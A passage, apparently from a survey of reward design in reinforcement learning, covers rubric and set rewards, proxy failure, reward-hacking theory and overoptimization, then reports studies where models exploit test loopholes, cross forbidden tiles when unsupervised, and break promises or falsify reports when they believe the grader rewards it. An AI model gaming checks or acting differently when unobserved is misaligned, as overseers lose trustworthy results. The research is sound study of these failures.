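Such a list is a simple rubric, a set of criteria that a judge checks one by one. Each criterion has a weight, which is negative if the criterion describes behaviour to avoid. The usual reward is the total weight of the criteria that the answer meets, divided by the sum of the positive weights. The trainer keeps the result between 0 and 1.

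*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that, in this sum, meeting easy criteria can make up for missing a critical one. Suppose a rubric for a question about chest pain gives a weight of 3 to advising emergency care and a weight of 1 to each of five minor points. An answer that gives only the emergency advice scores 3/8. One that covers every minor point but leaves out the emergency advice scores 5/8, so training favours it.

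The paper instead groups criteria and awards a group's weight only if the answer meets every criterion in it. With scores of 0 or 1, this is the minimum rule applied within each group. An answer can no longer make up for failing one criterion by meeting another in the same group. The drawback is that an answer gets no credit for meeting only some of a group's criteria. If a model meets each of four criteria half the time, independently of the others, it meets all four only about 6% of the time, so many groups of sampled answers would give no signal.

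Neither rule covers what the rubric leaves out. In a medical experiment from *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), leading models judging with the rubric preferred the trained model's answer to the base model's on 85.8% of prompts. When the same leading models compared the answers without the rubric, they preferred the base model's on 78.4%. The training run already used a strong judge, so better checking would not have removed the gap. The paper attributes such reversals to qualities that rubrics often omit, such as factual precision, relevance and conciseness. A rubric that mostly lists things to include rewards coverage, so a model can raise its score by covering more even if the answer gets worse in other ways.

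*Rubric Dropout* (2026) finds a similar pattern on tasks unlike those used in training. Quality rises and then declines as training on a rubric continues. As a remedy, it proposes scoring a random selection of the criteria each time. If all criteria have equal weight and an equal chance of selection, the average reward is the same as with the full rubric. Any benefit must therefore come from how training proceeds, since the target hasn't changed.

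### Selected and ranked lists

When an output is a list, its entries are easy to score, but their value may depend on which other entries appear and in what order. Zhao and colleagues scored the shots chosen for a trailer with F1, a measure that balances precision against coverage. If the agent selects n shots, the real trailer uses m, and c shots are in both, then

F1 = 2c/(n + m).

Suppose the real trailer uses 10 of 20 candidate shots. Selecting five shots, all of them right, gives an F1 of 0.67. Selecting all 20 also gives 0.67, while selecting ten with eight right gives 0.80. F1 therefore penalizes selecting too few shots as well as too many. Adding a shot raises the expected score if its chance of being right is greater than c/(n + m), which is half the current F1. At an F1 of 0.8, a shot with a 41% chance of being right is worth including. If the ten-shot selection were scored on precision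 alone, an added shot would need a chance of more than 80%.

This score worked well as an outcome reward. Training on it raised the average F1 from 0.657 to 0.821, compared with 0.478 for selecting every candidate. Ordering the shots was harder. The reward for ordering was agreement with the order in the real trailer, and outcome rewards alone raised the ordering score from 0.303 to 0.500.

Search engines must choose which documents to show and in what order. Their standard measure, normalized discounted cumulative gain (nDCG), adds up the relevance of the listed documents, with less weight for lower positions, and divides by the total for the best possible order. Xu, Tran and colleagues tested how much worse a ranking system performs if it learns only from this one number per list, in *Reinforcement Learning To Rank With Coarse-grained Labels* (2022). They trained four reinforcement learning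 methods on the nDCG of whole lists, and two ordinary networks on relevance labels for each document. The table gives the best result from each group for the top ten documents.

| Dataset | Documents per query | One score per list | A label for each document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo | 23 | 0.725 | 0.742 |
| MSLR-WEB10K | 123 | 0.257 | 0.421 |

The single score did nearly as well with short lists of candidates and much worse with long ones. One would expect this if the difficulty is working out which of many documents accounted for the score. But the Yahoo data also had three times as many queries and possibly more informative features, and the experiments did not separate these causes. They also compared reinforcement learning with supervised training, so the missing document labels may not explain the whole gap.

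## Why a proxy reward and the intended objective come apart

Trainers use proxy scores, such as F1 for a film trailer or a rubric for a medical answer, because the quality they care about is too hard to measure directly. Goodhart's law, an adage from work on monetary policy, states that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

Exact checkers are proxies too. Wang and colleagues point out that a checker that looks only at the final answer gives a sound proof and an invented argument the same score.

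Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, apply an earlier classification of the ways this can happen:

- **Regressional:** the proxy contains noise, so choosing high scores also means choosing lucky errors.
- **Extremal:** training moves the outputs into a range where the proxy no longer tracks the goal. Longer answers may be better up to a point and then stop improving.
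- **Causal:** a feature goes along with quality without producing it. Informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer doesn't make it informative.
- **Adversarial:** the agent actively manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues thought their models too weak to do this.

### When two rewards can disagree

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the average rewards of a policy π under two reward functions. The pair is hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

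J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Switching from π to π′ then raises one reward and lowers the other. If the set contains no such policies, the pair is unhackable.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is 1 for each clean room, but the proxy gives a point only for the attic and the bedroom. If a policy is a fixed list of rooms to clean, this proxy is unhackable, because no list scores higher than another on the proxy and lower on the true reward. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms, but lower on the true reward.

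The safe case is safe only if the robot can't act randomly. Suppose it can flip a coin and clean the attic only on heads. The two-room proxy is then hackable too, because the coin-flipping robot averages 0.5 under both rewards, while a robot that cleans only the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. Over all policies that may randomize, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy in the same order or if one of them gives every policy the same value. For an agent that produces a single answer, the proof is short:

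1. If the pair is unhackable and neither reward is constant, some policy is best under both rewards and some policy is worst under both.
2. Mixing the best policy with the worst, in varying proportions, gives every average reward in between.
3. Take any other policy π. One mixture matches its first reward and one matches its second.
4. If these two mixtures differ, the mixture halfway between them beats π under one reward and loses to it under the other. The pair would then be hackable.
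5. The two mixtures must therefore be the same for every π, so both rewards rank all policies alike.

The theorem assumes a finite number of states and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current state and action. It still holds if the set of policies contains only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic ones. But if the set is finite, there is always an unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently. This exception doesn't apply to language models, because training can adjust their probabilities continuously.

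The proof also assumes that average reward is linear in the probabilities, so it does not cover set rewards, for which this is false. A set reward and an item reward can still conflict, as in the earlier example where pass@8 rose while pass@1 fell.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of hackability is strict. It counts any disagreement between the proxy and the intended objective about which of two policies is better, however small the disagreement and however unlikely training is to reach either policy. Almost every proxy is hackable in this sense, so the definition can't distinguish dangerous proxies from usable ones.

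### Proxies that hold under a reference policy

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a reference policy, because designers choose proxies that track the goal within the ordinary range of behaviour they picture. A proxy is r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is r, with r above zero, over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy does.

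This excludes cases that nobody would call hacking. Maximizing the negative of the true reward lowers the true reward, but the negative isn't a plausible proxy. A mediocre policy that is still better than the reference doesn't count as hacking either.

In one of their environments, a few automated cars help regulate traffic, and the goal is to keep total commuting time low. Average speed is a reasonable proxy because, with human drivers, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. A policy trained to maximise average speed blocks the motorway's on-ramps. Traffic on the motorway then moves fast while the cars on the ramps wait indefinitely.

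A small example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) allows an exact calculation. A model has three possible outputs.

| Output | Reference probability | True value | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Second | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Third | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Under the reference policy, the proxy reward correlates strongly with the true value (0.88). But the third output has the highest proxy reward and the lowest true value. The next table shows the KL-penalized optimum derived earlier for decreasing values of the penalty β.

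| Policy | Share of third output | Proxy reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| β = 0.1 | 4% | 0.59 | 0.82 |
| β = 0.035 | 7% | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| β = 0.01 | 23% | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| β = 0.005 | 69% | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| No penalty | 100% | 0.64 | 0.40 |

At first the proxy mainly separates the first output from the second, which it does correctly. Once the second output has almost disappeared, the only choice left is between the first and the third, which the proxy ranks incorrectly.

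Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on the true gain. If σ and σ_proxy are the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards under the reference policy, then

(true gain)/σ ≥ (1/r) × [(proxy gain)/σ_proxy − √((1 − r²)χ²)].

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence, the average of π/π_ref − 1 over outputs sampled from the new policy. At β = 0.035 in the example, the bound guarantees a true value of at least 0.83, and the actual value is 0.86. The chi-squared divergence grows much faster than the KL divergence when a policy shifts to outputs that the reference policy rarely gives. A policy that always gives the third output has a KL divergence of 3.9 from the reference and a chi-squared divergence of 49.

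They tested the definition in five environments. For tasks with many steps, their penalty compares how often the two policies take each action in each state, because a small change in each action can lead to very different states. The table gives the median true reward over five runs; higher is better.

| Environment | Reference policy | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy, KL penalty on actions | Proxy, chi-squared penalty |
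|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic control | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Policies trained on the proxy alone did worse than the reference policy in all five cases, so all five meet the definition of hacking. The results with penalties are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers report each method's results at its best penalty strength, and finding that strength requires knowing the true reward.

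A correlation under the reference policy also gives no information about behaviour that this policy never produces. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) notes that the constraint becomes vacuous for such behaviour, and the bound above excludes policies that produce it.

### What selection does to errors

A proxy can mislead even when its errors average zero. Suppose an output's score is its true value plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The scores then have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The largest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.77, so the best of 16 proxy scores averages 1.77 × 1.41, or about 2.50.

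To find the true value behind that score, Gao and colleagues use the formula

expected true value = score × Var(true value) / [Var(true value) + Var(error)],

which applies when both means are zero. The fraction here is 1/2, so the chosen output has a true value of about 1.25 on average, and the other 1.25 is error. Choosing by true value would have given 1.77. Across all 16 outputs the errors still average zero, but the output with the top score probably got there partly by luck.

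Under these assumptions, selecting from more samples always raises the expected true value of the sample chosen. With 1,000 samples, the best score averages 4.58, while the true value of that sample averages 2.29. More selection can lower the expected true value only if one of the assumptions fails.

The errors may have a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of an extreme error falls more slowly than any exponential. Suppose an error exceeds t with probability 1/t², for t above 1, while true values follow a standard normal distribution. Among 10,000 outputs, the largest error is typically around 100, while the largest true value is about 4. The output with the top score therefore almost certainly has a huge error and an ordinary true value. As the number of samples grows, the average gain in true value from choosing the top-scoring output shrinks towards zero.

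Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, work out the limits for best-of-N selection, which returns the highest-scoring of N samples, when the true reward is bounded and the error is independent of it:

- With normal errors, the true reward approaches its maximum.
- With Laplace errors, whose tails fall exponentially, it levels off somewhere between the average and the maximum.
- With heavy-tailed errors, it returns to the average of an unselected output.

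The true reward may start to decline too late for anyone to notice. In their simulations with Student's t errors, which have heavier tails when there are fewer degrees of freedom, the true reward began to fall within 512 samples for 6 degrees of freedom or fewer. With 30 degrees of freedom, it was still rising at 512 samples, although in theory it must eventually fall.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a KL penalty doesn't solve the problem. Suppose that under the reference policy, the proxy reward exceeds t with probability 1/t². A policy that scores above 1,000 one time in a hundred, and otherwise behaves like the reference, gains at least 10 points on average with a KL divergence of only about 0.08. A policy that scores above a million one time in 100,000 gains as much with a KL divergence of about 0.00015. The proxy reward can therefore grow without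 limit while the policy stays almost identical to the reference and earns almost the same true reward. If the proxy reward were normally distributed with variance 1, a gain of 10 would require a KL divergence of at least 50.

Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value is unbounded, then weakening the penalty raises the true value without limit. They doubt that real errors are independent. The two reward models they examined, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, appeared to have light-tailed scores, though one test was ambiguous. A bounded reward rules out this failure but not hacking in general, since hacking occurs in the three-output example even though all its rewards lie between 0 and 1.

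Even normal errors can cause a decline if their spread depends on the quality of the output. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, let right and wrong answers have normal scores with means μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w. If right answers score higher on average but wrong ones vary more, selection helps at first and then hurts. The best wrong score catches up with the best right score at roughly

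n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)].

With means of 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 1 and 1.5, n* is about 7. Lowering the second standard deviation to 1.25 raises n* to about 3,000. Gui and colleagues prove a similar result for graded rewards. In the limit, selection returns outputs from the level of true reward where the proxy's errors vary most, even if that level is worse than choosing at random.

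### Errors under a maximum and under an average

The same reasoning applies when a trainer rewards a set of outputs according to its best score. Suppose an agent can write three kinds of output. A judge rates the first accurately, always overrates the second by 1, and rates the third with a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2.

| Kind of output | True value | Average score | Expected best of 16 scores |
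|---|---|---|---|
| Accurately rated | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always overrated | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Erratically rated | 0 | 0 | 3.5 |

Averaging the scores favours the output whose error is consistently positive, while taking the maximum favours the one whose error varies most, even though that output is worth nothing. With these numbers, the maximum already favours the worthless output in sets of three.

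Right-or-wrong checkers can produce the same reversal across many problems. Suppose one kind of bad answer always passes the checker on 30% of problems and never on the rest, while another kind has an independent 10% chance of passing on every problem. The first kind averages a reward of 0.3 whether the trainer scores single answers or the best of 16. The second averages 0.1 for single answers but 0.81 for the best of 16.

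A maximum isn't a worse reward than an average overall. A checker that sometimes rejects good work distorts a maximum much less, because one accepted answer is enough. But the checker's occasional false approvals, which have little effect on an average, become the main thing that training can exploit.

### Overoptimization curves

Gao and colleagues measured how the true reward changes as optimization continues. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true, or "gold", reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the labelled pairs. Finally, they optimized against each proxy by best-of-n selection or reinforcement learning.

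The gold reward rose and then fell while the proxy reward kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the curves fitted

- best-of-n selection: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. Under the first formula the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the whole gain has gone. The researchers proposed this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

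Larger proxies and more training data led to higher gold rewards. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance. Increasing the policy from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters hardly changed where the gold reward peaked. A KL penalty acted like stopping early and didn't measurably improve the gold reward at a given KL distance, though the researchers warn that this could depend on their settings.

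*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the second formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model. These methods can therefore overoptimize even though they have no explicit proxy.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much true reward a given amount of preference data can support. If M is the number of comparisons and K the allowed KL divergence, they show that the achievable gain grows roughly as

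√min(log M, K).

Increasing K helps only up to about log M, where M is the number of comparisons. Beyond that, the policy has learned what it can from the data and risks exploiting the proxy's errors. Adding data also has steeply diminishing returns. If the gain is proportional to √log M, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 increases the gain by only 40%.

The experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxy models with 0.6 to 4 billion. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward and log M explained 99.0%, too small a difference to favor either. Growth proportional to √M or M fitted far worse. The theory assumes normally distributed rewards, and both this study and Gao's used a gold model in place of people.

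A decline is not inevitable at the budgets people use. Gui and colleagues found that, across 65 combinations of task and reward model, failures in the top scores were rare and all occurred in code generation. However, they tested only 32 answers per prompt, and they prove that no finite pool can rule out a decline at larger sizes.

A model can quickly learn to exploit a systematic gap in its verifier. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained a model to explain decisions by citing the features behind them. After 150 steps with an exact verifier, the true reward on held-out cases had risen from 0.731 to an average of 0.871. With a verifier that checked only whether the cited features were sufficient, the proxy reward reached 0.940 while the true reward fell to 0.667. One explanation from late in training cited eight features when only three mattered, which made the list trivially sufficient.

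### Errors that do little harm

Some errors leave the training target unchanged. Suppose a checker rejects right answers at random with probability a and accepts wrong ones with probability b. If R is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is

b + (1 − a − b)R.

As long as a + b is below 1, this ranks every policy exactly as R does. The noise slows learning, but there is nothing to exploit.

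Experiments with noisy rewards give mixed results. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on programming problems, with language models as judges. The model's peak score was 0.900 when real tests supplied the reward, 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge. Each judge was used in only one run. With the smaller judge, the reward rose while the score on real tests declined.

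*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports losses of up to 11.4% as the share of incorrect annotations in the training data increased. This may be partly because an incorrect reference answer causes the right answer to be marked wrong every time the problem comes up, so these errors don't cancel out as random ones do.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, ask which errors matter to a policy gradient. Their analysis starts from the fact that the direct push on an output is its probability times its advantage. Two kinds of error are then mostly harmless:

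- An output with a wrong reward below the policy's starting average generally loses probability anyway, so the exact reward hardly matters unless the output was in fact the best one.
- A wrong reward for a very improbable output has little effect, because the output's own low probability scales down its push. The guarantee covers only a limited amount of training, and the probability must be exponentially small in the length of training.

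An error in the proxy reward can even help. Suppose the best output has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.01, a decent one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 0.3, and many bad outputs with a reward of −1 share the remaining probability. The average reward is −0.44. The push toward an output is its probability times its advantage, which is its reward minus the average. This is 0.01 × 1.44, or about 0.014, for the best output and 0.3 × 1.24, or about 0.37, for the decent one. Training therefore concentrates on the decent output until the average approaches 0.8, the best output's advantage shrinks to about 0.2, and progress nearly stops.

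If the trainer wrongly gives the decent output −1 as well, only the best output has a positive advantage, and probability moves straight to it. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily large if the best output starts rare enough. By the same mechanism, overrating a bad output can delay learning even when its reward stays below the best output's.

These proofs assume a simplified policy with a single prompt and exact gradients. The result about helpful errors also assumes that raising the score of one output doesn't directly raise another's. In real models, similar outputs share parameters, so reinforcing a decent output that resembles the best one may also make the best one more likely.

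The researchers also tested the idea on Qwen3-1.7B, which they trained to satisfy two constraints in each answer. When one constraint was much easier at the start, a model given half a point for each could learn only the easy one, while a model rewarded only for satisfying both learned both. When the two were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work. In some runs, however, partial credit succeeded where the all-or-nothing reward failed.

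The theory also explains why the same proxy can be dangerous under one method and fairly safe under another. In the earlier three-output example, the initial push is about 0.033 for the good first output and 0.002 for the overrated third, so a policy gradient without a penalty would settle on the first output and might stay there for a very long time. Best-of-100 selection would sample the third output at least once in 87% of cases, and would choose it in all of those cases.

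Ranking accuracy, the usual test of a reward model, measures how often the model scores the better answer higher, and it counts every mistake equally. Shang and colleagues trained four language models with 13 reward models each. A version of ranking accuracy that ignored probably harmless mistakes usually predicted the results better, but the correlations stayed below 0.4 and were sometimes negative.

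### A wrong measure and a wrong unit

All the errors so far come from misjudging what is being scored. A reward can also measure the wrong thing accurately. In the bug-report example, the designer wants distinct faults but the judge counts valid reports, so the reward is a proxy even if the judge assesses every report correctly.

This proxy meets Laidlaw and colleagues' definition if a whole batch counts as one action. When the agent aims evenly at the five faults, the number of valid reports in a batch has a correlation of 0.55 with the number of distinct faults it covers. But training on valid reports leads the agent to report only the easy fault, so the correlation breaks down even though each individual score is correct.

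The script that counts each different error message as a new fault scores the right unit, the batch, but measures it wrongly. A better test for duplicates would fix the script, whereas the item reward would stay flawed even if every report were judged perfectly, because it scores reports one at a time. A designer can tell the two defects apart by imagining a judge that makes no mistakes. If the best policy under that judge's scores still isn't the one the designer wants, the reward scores the wrong unit.

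An item score can still serve a goal about a set if the designer chooses it with the set in mind. Kleinberg and Raghu (2015), in *Team Performance with Test Scores*, study how to pick a team when its success depends on its best member's result. Suppose one kind of candidate always scores 1, and another scores 3 with probability 0.3 and otherwise 0. The first kind has the higher average, 1 against 0.9. But the best score in a team of ten is always 1 with the first kind and averages about 2.9 with the second.

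Kleinberg and Raghu prove that selecting candidates by tests of individual performance produces poor teams for such goals, while selecting them by tests of potential produces a team whose performance is within a constant factor of the best team's. In the example, scoring each candidate by the expected best of ten tries would lead to choosing the right kind. They also identify other team goals for which no test of individuals, however accurate, can be used to select a nearly optimal team.

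## What trained agents have done with imperfect rewards

In 2016, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI described an agent they had trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. They wanted it to finish the race but rewarded it for its game score, which comes from hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored about 20% more than human players on average.

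That agent had no concept of a reward. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, uses the case to distinguish reward hacking from reward-seeking, which is reasoning about what will earn reward and acting on the answer. Either can occur without the other. A coding model is seeking reward without hacking if the only reason it doesn't fake its test results is that it expects a grader to catch it.

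### Gridworlds for language models

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) rebuilt a set of small test environments from 2017, the AI Safety Gridworlds, for language models. The model sees a map drawn in text characters and chooses a move. In some environments, the observed reward, which training can use, differs from a hidden reward that measures what the designer intended.

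In the Absent Supervisor environment, the shortest path to the goal crosses a forbidden tile. The observed reward penalizes crossing it only when a supervisor is present, while the hidden reward always does. In the Boat Race environment, the agent earns observed reward for entering arrow tiles in the right direction, while the hidden reward measures progress around the circuit.

The researchers first tested four existing models, giving them the map and the possible moves but not the goal or the reward. In Absent Supervisor, GPT-5-mini averaged 28.1 on observed reward and 13.4 on hidden reward. But the models took the shortcut whether or not a supervisor was present, so the gap isn't evidence that they exploited the supervisor's absence. In Boat Race, GPT-5-mini stepped back and forth over one arrow, which resembled what the CoastRunners boat did but earned it only 9.4 of a possible 50 or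 so. Some of these failures were probably misunderstandings, since Qwen3-235B-Instruct's hidden reward rose from −9.1 to 22.0 when the researchers told it to complete laps.

Çağatan and Zhao trained Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters with GRPO on the observed reward. All of them scored near the minimum before training. The table gives approximate results for Absent Supervisor, where the maximum for both rewards is about 40.

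| Model | Observed reward | Hidden reward |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, without this training | 28 | 13 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, two of three training runs | 25 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, training not finished | 40 | 25 |

The largest model did best on both measures, but the gap remained about 15 points. Its observed reward was close to the maximum, so it must have almost never incurred the penalty. It seems to have learned to avoid the forbidden tile when a supervisor was present and to cross it otherwise.

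In Boat Race, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models settled into the back-and-forth loop, earning an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden reward near zero. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which completed laps without any training on the task, earned an observed reward of about 24. The observed reward therefore barely favored laps over the loop, and the trained models found the loop first.

Çağatan and Zhao attribute the failures to poor exploration. The models are competent enough to find a rewarding strategy at once, and training reinforces it before they try anything else. Prompts that encouraged exploration, a longer record of past moves and a bonus for random token choices did not fix this. Crediting each step separately didn't help in Absent Supervisor either, because the models never sampled the safe path, so its steps could not be credited.

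Poor exploration can also cause bad behaviour even when the reward is exactly what the designer wants. In Island Navigation, the observed and hidden rewards are the same, yet the smaller models learned to walk into the water. Drowning ended the episode and stopped the loss of one point per step, so it scored better than wandering without finding the goal.

*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports that models exploited loopholes in four other artificial games, including one with a flawed metric and one where the model could tamper with its reward. Here too, models often learned to do this without being told to.

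### Predicting the evaluator before exploiting it

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* examines what a model learns before it starts to hack its reward. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct with GRPO on programming problems, using an incomplete set of tests with three deliberate loopholes. One loophole let a program return an object that counts as equal to anything, so every comparison with the right answer succeeded. A complete set of tests measured whether the programs were actually correct. The model saw only the problems, not the tests or a list of loopholes.

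By the end of training, the agent's pass rate on the flawed tests had risen to 0.86. Its pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12. About 65% of its solutions were hacks.

At each checkpoint, a saved version of the model, the researchers showed it the same collection of solutions and asked three questions. Does this solution solve the problem? Would the tests accept it? If they would accept a wrong solution, how does it get through? Two other language models graded the replies. The abilities appeared in this order:

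| Development | Training step |
|---|---|
| Judges whether a solution is correct | 27 |
| Predicts whether the tests will accept it | 47 |
| Identifies how to exploit the tests | 103 |
| Hacks at least a quarter of the time, at two checkpoints in a row | 164 |

The replies also helped predict later behaviour. Some checkpoints hacked less than 5% of the time but often gave replies that showed all three abilities. Twenty steps later, their hack rate averaged 37%. Checkpoints that already hacked 15% to 30% of the time but rarely showed all three abilities averaged 25% after another twenty steps.

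The model's reasoning also changed, defending hacked solutions as correct 82% of the time at step 40 but only 14% by step 200. Over the same period, the rate at which it described them as wrong rose from 11% to 74%. The model's answers to direct questions showed more knowledge of exploits than its reasoning during training, though asking how a wrong solution could pass may itself prompt the model to look for a loophole.

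The researchers then changed the reward at step 180, when the model was hacking about 40% of the time. When they closed two loopholes, 85% to 91% of hacks used the remaining one. When they used the complete tests as the reward, hacking fell to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, but the model's replies to the questions hardly changed. When they restored the flawed tests after 80 steps, hacking returned to 25% within 22 steps, whereas reaching that rate had taken 164 steps the first time.

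An accurate reward penalizes a model for using a loophole, but not for knowing about it. Once hacks become rare, training also has few left to penalize. The quick relapse is therefore unsurprising, even if the model wasn't hiding anything.

Much of the early learning could have happened during any successful coding training, because judging correctness and predicting test results are also useful for honest programming. To test whether these abilities contribute to hacking, the researchers removed the patterns of internal activity associated with all three abilities. The hack rate fell by 26 percentage points, while coding accuracy without an evaluator fell only from 0.61 to 0.59. But the model also produced fewer partly correct solutions that passed the flawed tests, so removing the patterns affected more than cheating.

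### Do agents learn to seek reward itself?

When a grader rewards what the developer wants, a model that tries to please the grader behaves the same as one that tries to do what the developer wants. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tell the two apart by changing what a model believes about its grader. OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research collaborated on the work, and a longer version appeared as *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*.

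The method has three steps:

1. The researchers generate thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one version of this world, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other version reverses the two preferences.
2. They train one copy of the model on each version. The documents describe what each party prefers but never how AI models behave, so the model can't simply copy an example.
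3. They give both copies the same task and compare their behaviour. The more the behaviour follows the grader's supposed preference, the more the model is seeking reward.

The preferences are not stated in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve them or recognise a test. It also matters that graders and users have conflicting preferences. If the model learned only that graders like a certain coding style, it might adopt that style because it inferred that users like it too.

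The researchers applied this to checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, but it needed that tool to finish the task. The table shows how often the model broke this promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
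|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The same pattern appeared in a second task, which gave the model an incentive to falsify regulatory reports. So the late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted.

Højmark and colleagues tested whether later checkpoints simply absorb the documents better. They used harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, and set four authorities against each other in pairs (the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law). Over four checkpoints and 14 coding evaluations, the average influence of the grader's preferences grew against each of the other three. Results for the pairs without the grader changed comparatively little, although better absorption of the documents should have affected them too.

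The measure also rose after training that taught models to hack. On one style choice, the open model gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 points, while a version that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained on exploitable coding tasks shifted by an average of 86. For Kimi K2.5, the average shift was 2 points before such training and 15 after.

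The evidence for growth during training comes from only one run, and the increase was smaller and less certain on some evaluations, including realistic programming exercises. The model might also treat the grader's preference as the best evidence of what counts as doing the task properly. Its different response to other authorities weakens that explanation but doesn't rule it out, since a fictional grader may seem more relevant to code than a memo from management.

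*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) independently applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after this type of training, and did not reproduce the effect. Olmo's training may not have produced reward-seeking, or the documents may not have changed its beliefs enough to affect its behaviour. Højmark and colleagues, who had to revise their documents and training recipe many times, warn that a null result on a new model could mean either.

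### Why reward-seeking might spread

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces trait selection decomposition, a framework that aims to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, such as the habit of reasoning about the grader.

The simplest such pressure follows from the policy gradient, whose direct push on an answer is its probability times its advantage. If a fraction f of answers have the trait, a small training step of size η gives

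change in f = η f(1 − f) × (average reward with the trait − average reward without it).

A trait becomes more common during training if answers that have it receive more reward on average, even if the reward function never checks for it. Suppose 10% of answers mention the grader and receive an average reward of 0.6, while the rest average 0.5. Mentions of the grader will become more common, whether they caused the higher reward or just tend to appear in more careful answers.

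*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests a related formula, the Price equation from evolutionary biology. The researchers trained a model with GRPO on school maths problems, rewarding only correct answers, and tracked features of its internal activity. They measured these features at the 12th layer and trained only later layers, so a given text always produced the same feature values, and the averages could change only if the model wrote different texts. Over 20 updates, the equation accurately accounted for changes in features that the reward did not target. This supports a rival explanation of the o3 results, in which sensitivity to the grader is a by-product of some other trait that earned reward.

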